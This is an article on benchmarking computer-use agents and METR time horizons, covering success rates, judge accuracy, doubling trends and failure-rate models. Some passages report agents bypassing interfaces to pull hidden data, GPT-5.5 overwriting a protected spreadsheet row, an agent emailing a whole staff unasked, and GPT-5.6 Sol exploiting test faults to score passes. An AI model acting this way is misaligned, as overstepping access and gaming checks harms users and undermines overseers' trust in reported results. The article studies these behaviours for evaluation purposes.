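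This may be why tasks that are easy for people aren't reliably easy for agents. Only 11.1% of the tasks that should take a skilled person less than half an hour were also easy for agents, which the researchers defined as an average partial score above 0.7. Another 44.4% were hard, with an average below 0.3. Length still matters a lot, though, and none of the models in that analysis completed any task that takes people more than about two and three quarter hours.

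### OS-Omni: screenshots only, on six platforms

OSWorld 2.0 lets agents write code and edit files, so its scores don't isolate the ability to use an interface. OS-Omni (Shen et al., November 2026) comes closer because it gave agents only screenshots and, on desktops, let them act only through the mouse and keyboard. Agents couldn't run shell commands from their code or use the clipboard through a script.

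Of the 300 tasks, 48 are on each of six platforms (Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web), and 12 combine a desktop with an Android phone. People needed 67.54 steps per task on average, compared with 15 for OSWorld. If an agent got each step right 99% of the time and never noticed a mistake, it would complete 67 steps without an error only about half the time.

Sixty percent of the tasks use applications that the researchers built themselves, including a shop, a bank and a travel agency. This lets every run start from the same accounts and orders, and nobody spends real money when an agent makes a mistake. These are the success rates, in percent, for people and the three best models:

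| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 78.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| Linux | 74.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.8 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 39.6 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 18.8 |
| Android | 72.6 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Web | 76.9 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| Average of the rows | 77.3 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 58.6 |

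Opus 5.5's overall lead depends on the 12 combined tasks, which count as much in the average as each set of 48 tasks. Opus 5.5 solved three more of the combined tasks than GPT-6 Astra. If every task counted equally, Astra would lead by one task, 201 to 200, and people would average 76.5%.

Success rates vary widely across platforms for the models but little for people. All three models beat people on Linux, while the best iOS score is 33.5 points below the human one and the best macOS score is 25.6 points below. Touchscreens can't fully explain this, because two of the models beat people on Android. A more likely cause is the training data. Linux and Android are free to copy and easy to run on rented servers, and OS-Omni's web tasks also run on Linux, whereas macOS and iOS tasks need Apple hardware. Developers can train their agents far more cheaply on the platforms where the agents now do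 best. However, nobody has tested this explanation on OS-Omni, and differences in interface design may also contribute.

Shen and colleagues sorted the common errors into four groups. Agents clicked a control next to the right one or misread a crowded screen. They lost track of copied information or forgot to produce one of the required files. They made an edit that looked right on the screen but didn't save it. They acted before a page had loaded or overlooked a dialog box.

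In both the duplicated bank transfer and the faulty travel bookings mentioned earlier, the agent failed to keep track of what it had done. A confirmation page for the second transfer looks much like one for the first, so a glance at the final screen wouldn't reveal the duplicate. The number of travel bookings was right, so the agent would have had to compare each one with the original request to find the problem.

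OS-Omni's default limit of three past steps probably makes such errors more likely. If so, some of the gap between agents and people comes from memory rather than vision, because people did the work in one sitting and could remember what they had done.

### How much vision does an agent need?

StateAct is a harness that reverses the usual order of work by trying code before the screen. Its main agent can't use the mouse or keyboard on the live screen, so it finds the relevant files and databases and works on them with shell commands, Python and a file editor. A separate agent with access to the screen takes over when the main agent can't find another way, for example to drag an object across a canvas. A third agent handles websites, mostly by reading the structure of the page. Before the run ends, an independent check inspects the saved result without using the main agent's account of its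 work.

With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct completed 26.9% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, up from 20.6% in the benchmark's own harness. The partial score rose from 54.8% to 61.6%, and the cost fell from about $72 to about $7.80 per task. The agent with screen access took part in only 28 of the 108 tasks. For example, in the calendar task, the main agent wrote the events directly into the calendar file, and the screen agent only checked that they appeared in the calendar program.

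The binary gain is about seven tasks, so some of it could be due to chance. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct scored almost the same as the reference harness (78.4% against 77.3%). Yang and colleagues argue that small misreadings of the screen do little harm in a short task but add up over hundreds of steps. The results fit that explanation, but long tasks also benefit from other parts of the harness, such as starting some subtasks with a fresh context window.

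It would be easy to conclude that agents hardly need vision. The other versions that Yang and colleagues tested, all with Claude Opus 4.8 as the main model, suggest otherwise:

| Set-up on OSWorld 2.0 | Binary score (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full StateAct | 26.9 | 61.6 |
| Reference harness, working from screenshots | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| StateAct, but the main agent operates the screen itself | 18.5 | 51.3 |
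| StateAct with a weaker model operating the screen | 18.5 | 43.2 |
| Bash (a command shell) alone | 15.7 | 45.9 |

Bash alone did worse than the reference harness, which worked from screenshots. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of vision, because the bash-only version also lacked the helper agents and the final check. The reference harness wasn't purely visual either, since agents on OSWorld 2.0 could also use a terminal. About 37% of the older Claude Opus 4.7's activity involved code and files, roughly the same share as the graphical interface.

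Swapping in the weaker screen model gives cleaner evidence because it changed only one part of the system. The swap lowered the partial score by 18 points, even though full StateAct needed screen control in only about a quarter of the tasks. On four other benchmarks, which have shorter tasks or run on phones, it changed the score by less than three points. So on long desktop tasks, an agent needs to operate the screen well even if it does so only occasionally.

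The figure of 28 tasks also understates the use of vision because it counts only screen control. StateAct's main agent could also look at image files, such as scanned documents, which an agent without vision could not do.

*OSWorld 2.0* treats it as a safety concern when agents bypass the visible interface on their own initiative. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents did this in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. An interface may hide a field or require confirmation for good reason. In one task, GPT-5.5 edited a workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. StateAct shows that direct access can make agents more accurate and much cheaper, but its benchmark score doesn't show whether a bank or an employer would allow such access.

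### When another model judges the result

OS-Omni and most of OSWorld 2.0 score agents with programs that inspect the final files and records. Writing such a program for every task takes a lot of work and is hard when many different results would be acceptable, as with a logo. Developers therefore also use language models as judges. On OSWorld 2.0, 11.53% of the total score comes from models that grade with yes-or-no checklists.

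StateAct's final check is one such judge, and it was good at catching missing work. In one run it found that the agent had saved only eight of 14 calendar events. But it approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It could confirm that a file existed in the right place, but when it worked out the contents again from the same documents, it often repeated the agent's mistake.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) tested judges on recordings of people using computers. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair gave examples in which someone had competently completed the wrong task. In one example, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon, recoloured it and exported it. The judge has to notice the wrong shape in a recording of 115 steps.

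The benchmark has 1,373 instruction-recording pairs, 528 of which form a hard set. The best judge on that set was GPT-5.5, running in Codex so it could search the recording with tools. It accepted 71.8% of the valid runs and rejected 90.0% of the failed ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 80.9%, compared with 50% for a judge that always gives the same answer.

Tools didn't help every judge. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy rose from 68.6% to 80.9% when it could choose which screenshots to inspect, but Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. Without tools, Qwen accepted 93.8% of the valid runs but rejected only 61.5% of the failed ones. That puts its balanced accuracy close to GPT-5.5's with tools, but its mistakes would affect a benchmark very differently.

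Suppose an agent succeeds in 20 runs out of 100, and these runs are as hard to judge as those in the hard set. GPT-5.5 would accept about 14 of the 20 successes and eight of the 80 failures, so it would report a success rate of 22%. This is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, and about a third of the accepted runs would be failures. Qwen would accept about 19 of the successes and 31 of the failures, and would report 50%. A developer who trained a new agent on the runs Qwen accepted would be training it mostly on failures.

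These error rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Lù and colleagues chose the hard set because three other models had trouble with it, and GPT-5.5 scored 92.6% on the easier set. Real agents also fail in more obvious ways, such as crashing or repeating the same click. But a busy user might also miss the failure in a competent-looking run that breaks one condition. In one example, an agent sent an update to a company's whole staff, although the instruction hadn't asked for that. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the run a success, and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

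The judges in AgentHorizon saw only screenshots and a log of actions, so they had the same problem with spreadsheet cells. If a cell shows 1,240 and the screenshots never include the formula bar, a judge can't tell whether the agent entered a formula or typed the number, but a checking program that opens the file can.

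## Task length as a measure of capability

METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different sizes on one scale, based on how long they take skilled people, whereas a success rate depends on which tasks are in the benchmark. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should complete about half of the two-hour tasks, a larger share of shorter ones and a smaller share of longer ones.

GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The best models of early 2026 had horizons more than a thousand times as long.

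### From working times to a curve

The original task suite combined three collections of software and research tasks, which took people between one second and 16 hours each, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). When METR has no reliable times from its paid professionals, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

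Before testing a model, METR tries it on a small set of practice tasks and picks a suitable harness. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by breaking the rules, and METR normally counts those as failures.

The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

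p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here t is the time people need for a task, p(t) is the agent's predicted chance of success, and h is the 50% horizon. The number b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, every doubling of task length changes the exponent by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half.

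On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to find b. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the formula gives

b × log₂(289 / 27) = ln 4, so b = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41.

With this value of b, the odds of success fall by about a third every time the task length doubles. They are even at 289 minutes and 2 to 3 at 578 minutes, which is a 40% chance. In the other direction, the odds grow by half every time the length halves. Extending the curve to higher success rates gives these lengths:

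| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | METR's figure |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's figure |
| 90% | 7 minutes | extrapolation |
| 95% | 2 minutes | extrapolation |
| 99% | 7 seconds | extrapolation |

The same model can have a time horizon of nearly five hours or of half an hour, depending on the failure rate its user can accept.

The seven seconds in the last row should not be taken literally, because the formula has a single slope for easy and hard tasks. If an agent's failures are scattered over a wide range of long tasks, the fitted curve is shallow everywhere, so it predicts failures on trivial tasks that the agent may never get wrong. The 80% horizon also depends on the shape of the curve. If agents had a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, it would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but here it is less than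 a tenth.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to time people reliably on a task that takes a few seconds. Broken tasks would also distort the result. If the checks were wrong on 2% of the short tasks, a perfect agent would score 98% and would have no 99% horizon.

METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the ones it publishes, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. This follows from the formula if b stays the same across models, because each horizon is then a fixed fraction of h and all the horizons double in the same amount of time.

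### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026 METR replaced the suite of 170 tasks with a larger one of 228, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human time of another 53. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that agents could easily cheat on. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

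METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. The table shows six of them, in minutes, with the 95% confidence interval for the new estimate:

| Model | Original suite | Revised suite | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
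| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

GPT-5's estimate rose by more than an hour, although the model did not change. METR's website still gives the old estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes as an example. Most of the changes in the table come from the new tasks and from chance, though METR also switched to different software for running the tests. On the old tasks, o3's estimate was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164.

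A second revision followed on 3 March, when METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. Too strong a penalty can make the curve too shallow. If an agent succeeds on most of the tasks, a shallow curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. The correction cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, by 17%, from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes. The January estimates in the table predate the correction, so those for the newer models are probably a little too high as well. Lee's April list, for instance, gives GPT-5 a horizon of three hours.

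METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR gave a lower bound because it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. The chart also does not cover every leading model. In May it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's best-known claim is that the horizon of the leading models grows exponentially, which means that it doubles in a roughly constant time. How long it takes depends on where one starts counting:

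| Models released | Original suite | Revised suite | Growth per year on the revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The growth per year in the last column is calculated from the doubling times. The first row shows the well-known doubling time of about seven months. The two figures in that row agree partly because METR never retested the models from before 2023 and used their old estimates in both columns.

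On the original suite, the horizon grew 26-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 29 months later, or one doubling every 6.2 months. On the revised suite, it grew 61-fold, or one doubling every 4.9 months. The models and dates are the same, so the whole difference comes from how METR measured the horizons. The revised estimate was lower for GPT-4 and higher for GPT-5, which raised the measured growth rate.

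The doubling times get shorter towards the bottom of the table, so progress seems to have sped up, but the lower rows are based on fewer models, and METR gives no confidence interval for the last one. With an 89-day doubling time, the time horizon would have grown from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 60 hours by the middle of September. That is far outside the range the suite can measure, so its results could not confirm or refute that rate.

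A doubling time of about four months fits the recent models better than either extreme. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, also gives four months and attributes the figure to METR's original plot. However, METR's March 2025 paper gave seven months for the whole period and mentioned four months only as a possible acceleration in 2024.

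*WeirdML Time Horizons*, an independent series based on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, reports a similar rate of growth, with horizons doubling about every five months. The horizons themselves differ greatly from METR's. GPT-4 has a horizon of 24 minutes on WeirdML, seven times METR's estimate, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of about 38 hours, three times METR's. When METR looked at other kinds of work in 2025, it also found similar exponential trends but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A claim that agents can do 12-hour tasks therefore needs to specify which tasks and how often they succeed.

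Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, extended the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 167 hours takes another 3.8 doublings. At seven months per doubling, a model would reach 167 hours in the spring of 2028, and at four months in the spring of 2027. Both dates assume that the trend continues and that the 12-hour estimate is right.

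The paper also tested other curves. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown. When the data cover only the early part of an S-curve, small differences in them lead to very different estimates of where it levels off. The data show no sign of growth levelling off yet, but they can't rule out that it will later.

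### Why the measure reached its ceiling

To place an agent on the scale, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't. If the agent can do all of them, METR can tell that it ranks high on the scale, but not how high. By January METR was already warning that few of its tasks were still beyond the newest models.

Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks. Lee points out that the 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, going from the bottom of that range to the top takes well over a year. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 appeared to have twice the horizon of GPT-5.2, which was only two months older, but the interval is too wide to tell whether progress had suddenly sped up or METR's estimate was high by chance.

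METR calculates these intervals by bootstrapping. It draws random samples of task families, tasks and runs, and recalculates the horizon for each sample. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. If only a few long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%, leaving out two or three of them can move the crossing point by many hours. Running the agent more often helps only a little because many tasks come out the same way every time, so METR needs more long tasks to narrow the intervals.

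Timing people on long tasks is expensive. Timing three people on a month-long task would take about 500 hours of skilled work, and anyone who gives up after three weeks provides no completion time. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the revised suite that take eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. So results at the top of the scale, where all the leading models now score, depend mostly on people's judgement of how long a task would take.

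### Three horizons for one model

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into a different problem in June 2026. METR (2026) found that it broke the rules more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In the runs concerned, the agent took advantage of faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited, and so got a passing score without doing the work as intended. The horizon depends almost entirely on how one counts these runs:

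| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Each treatment makes a questionable assumption. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the agent couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, when it may have just found a quicker way to get the score. Counting them as successes credits the agent with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

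METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable, but it used the trend in place of a measurement that should have tested the trend. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

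The 11.3-hour figure reflects how the agent behaved in the tests as well as what it could do, so the drop from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours does not show that progress stopped between February and June. METR notes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model breaks the rules, so a different set-up might have given the same model a different horizon.

### Doubts about the human times

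Even with plenty of long tasks and well-behaved agents, the horizon would be only as accurate as the human task times used to calculate it. METR treats each of these times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons from METR's data without this assumption.

Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. METR averages only successful attempts, but someone who gave up after six hours might well have needed ten. Accounting for these failed attempts had a larger effect, lengthening the estimated task times and raising the agents' horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours,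 before counting the uncertainty about the agent itself.

METR suspects that its figures overstate how long the tasks take, because the people it pays to do them are new to each project. Someone who already knew the work would finish sooner, so using their times would also shorten the agents' time horizons.

The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and the ratio between an old model and a new one would stay the same. The trend can change only if the percentage error varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by putting stronger people on the harder tasks, though the published data can't test this. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the real growth would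 be faster than METR's estimate.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and that the tasks are so contrived that the results mean almost nothing. Much of his evidence about the tasks comes from METR's own paper. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involve working with or against other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes.

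His criticism is a strong objection to the popular reading of the graph, that an agent with a 12-hour horizon can replace an employee for a day and a half. METR rejects that reading too. But the graph still seems informative. Contrived tasks and a small sample could easily make the horizons wrong by a large factor, but they don't explain why models complete far longer tasks of the same kind every year, or why the growth rate on WeirdML is nearly the same. A better reason to distrust the trend would be evidence that developers train models on work that increasingly resembles METR's tasks. This is quite likely happening to some extent, since training works best on tasks that a program can check.

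### From index points to hours

The newest models exceed the range of METR's scale, so some forecasters estimate their time horizons from Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score for each model. It also estimates each benchmark's difficulty, so that the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty predicts the model's result on that benchmark. The index can therefore compare models that have not been tested on the same benchmarks.

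METR's curve works in a similar way, but METR bases a task's difficulty on the time people need to complete it, while the index infers difficulty from models' scores. Points on the index therefore don't translate directly into hours. The conversion has to be estimated from models that have both an index score and a time horizon. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the usual rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon.

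Within the range of models that METR has measured, this rule describes the data. Beyond that range, it is an extrapolation, and small errors grow quickly. Suppose a new model scores 20 points above the last model whose horizon was measured reliably. At five points per doubling, its horizon would be 16 times as long, but at six points per doubling, it would be only ten times as long. The rule also assumes that the same gain in general capability multiplies the time horizon on software tasks by as much at 40 hours as it did at 40 minutes. Very long tasks might depend more on memory or on noticing one's own mistakes, and benchmarks made of short questions barely test either.

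Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used an internal Anthropic index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He converted the index into hours rather than counting how many 40-hour tasks the models completed. Naam considers such estimates badly misleading because, in records from inside OpenAI and Google, the real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time are minutes long. His evidence concerns messier work than METR's, so it doesn't refute Todd's estimate as a forecast of METR's measure, but it does count against using that estimate to describe what agents can do in an office.

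The index is more useful for showing changes of pace, which don't require converting points into hours. According to Naam, METR found that Anthropic's internal index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI help with Anthropic's research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

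### Longer tasks and tasks of judgement

METR published a new round of results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also states that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. The longer tasks help with the shortage of tasks that the best models can't do, but they help less with the shortage of measured human times, because their lengths are also estimates.

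METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on work that a program can check. This is the most recent evidence on the trend, and it counts against the idea that progress stalled when the old task suite could no longer measure it.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could automate AI research, much of which consists of deciding what is worth doing. In one task, a model had to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the design. Newsroom America reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

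An agent designing an evaluation or choosing a research direction gets no error message or failed test to learn from. A badly designed evaluation can run perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Training is also difficult, because rewards are slow and expensive to produce when an expert has to read every design or when it takes months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

Models have improved somewhat even at designing evaluations. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at this, and it rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This seems slightly inconsistent with the report that none of the designs were useful. Perhaps a design can meet the bar without being good enough for METR's staff to use in their own work. Their standards are also probably high, since designing evaluations is their job, and an ordinary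 engineer might not have passed either.

A rating like "borderline above the bar" doesn't correspond to a number of hours, and two ratings a year apart don't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that the models fell short. For now, METR can show that agents complete longer and longer tasks when the goal is clear and a program can check the result, but it has no comparable curve for work in which somebody must first decide on the goal.

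## How agents keep going over long runs

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that spoils the result. In the simplest model, a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right independently with probability q, and a single mistake means failure. The chance of success is then q^n.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. That improvement adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps, but it raises the number of steps the agent has a 50% chance of completing from 69 to 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Time horizons can keep doubling even as the gains in accuracy per step shrink.

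Neither assumption holds for real agents. They fix some of their mistakes, which makes the formula too pessimistic, but their accuracy can also fall during a run, which makes it too optimistic.

### How one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls even when a model is told exactly what to do. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. In the main test, models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time.

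The best of these models, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Qwen3 32B's accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, either because the text in the context window grew longer or because it contained more wrong answers.

To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the invented history contained no mistakes, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and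 a long list of wrong sums is quite likely to continue with another.

Models trained to reason before answering did much better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models add far more numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 while still getting at least 80% of the totals right. For GPT-5, that means roughly one mistake in 10,000 additions.

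The models tested date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than an agent's usual work. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This judgment is subjective, because an agent that repeats a failed action may just be unable to find a better one. Still, the experiment gives harness builders a good reason to clear old mistakes out of the context window.

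### Do agents have a half-life?

The philosopher Toby Ord applied a similar model to METR's results, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, however far it has got. Its chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes is then

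p(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One would expect this pattern if long tasks consist of many subtasks, the agent has to succeed at all of them, and it rarely recovers from a failure.

The model puts the 80% point at ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% point. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. From its 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original suite, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. These are the success rates for Opus 4.5 that follow from Ord's model and from METR's curve:

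| Time people need | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

The constant rate predicts too much success on short tasks and too little on long ones. METR's curve is also a fitted model, so part of the difference could come from the shape of that curve, but the gap between 27 and 93 minutes is large.

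Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis by Hamilton (2026) had changed his mind. Hamilton added one parameter, k, which turns the formula into

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

If k is 1, the formula is Ord's original model. The failure rate seems to decline as the task goes on if k is below 1, and to rise if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. The formula fitted the data about as well as METR's.

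Even this doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's results. With k at 0.6, its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. Matching the measured 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected an unusually low k for this model and was puzzled when Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other agents. He suspects there is too little data on any single model.

### Recovery, or a mixture of tasks?

Agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Much of the risk may come at the start, when an agent has to understand the instruction and get the software running, and a capable agent may repair many of its later mistakes. People seem to be good at repairing theirs. On METR's tasks, they succeeded about half the time when a task was an hour and a half long. With a constant failure rate, their success rate would fall to 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%.

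However, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern without recovery. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks of every length and ten hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within each task. But overall it succeeds on 50% of 2.6-hour tasks and 80% of 38-minute tasks, a ratio of 0.24 between the two lengths. Its successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind, so its average success rate falls slowly and the agent appears to get steadier. A wider spread of difficulty would lower the ratio further. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

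*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve like METR's can't show which of these explanations is right. If the 80% point is at most a quarter of the 50% point, as it is for Opus 4.5, failure rates within tasks could be falling, constant or even rising.

Running each task twice can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on one task as to succeed once on a task twice as long. So the share of one-hour tasks on which both runs succeed should equal the success rate of single runs on two-hour tasks, even if some tasks are much harder than others. If the failure rate falls during a task, the share will instead match the single-run success rate on tasks longer than two hours. If it rises, the share will match the rate on tasks shorter than two hours.

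Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model for which the matching length was clearly more than double. For the five strongest models in the older data, including Opus 4.5, it was clearly less than double, which suggests that their failure rates rise. The newer data are less clear. The matching length was still clearly less than double for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test using runs started at different times, but for none of the ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

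The test also assumes the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. A rising failure rate might mean only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time people need to finish a task. Zhao's analysis therefore weakens a confident claim that agents get steadier more than it supports the claim that they get worse.

Differences between tasks probably explain much of the gap for Opus 4.5. The all-or-nothing pattern that METR found for GPT-5 is common in METR's data. Zhao cites an analysis in which all runs of a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

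### Checkpoints, notes and fresh starts

Tests let an agent catch a mistake before building on it. Suppose the 100-step task with 99% accuracy per step is divided into ten blocks of ten steps, with a perfect test after each block. The agent gets a block right on the first attempt 90% of the time. If it can return to the start of a failed block and try up to three times, its chance of completing the whole task rises from 37% to 99%, and it needs only about 111 steps on average.

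Real tests miss some mistakes. If each test missed half of the faulty blocks, the chance would be about 60%. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone.

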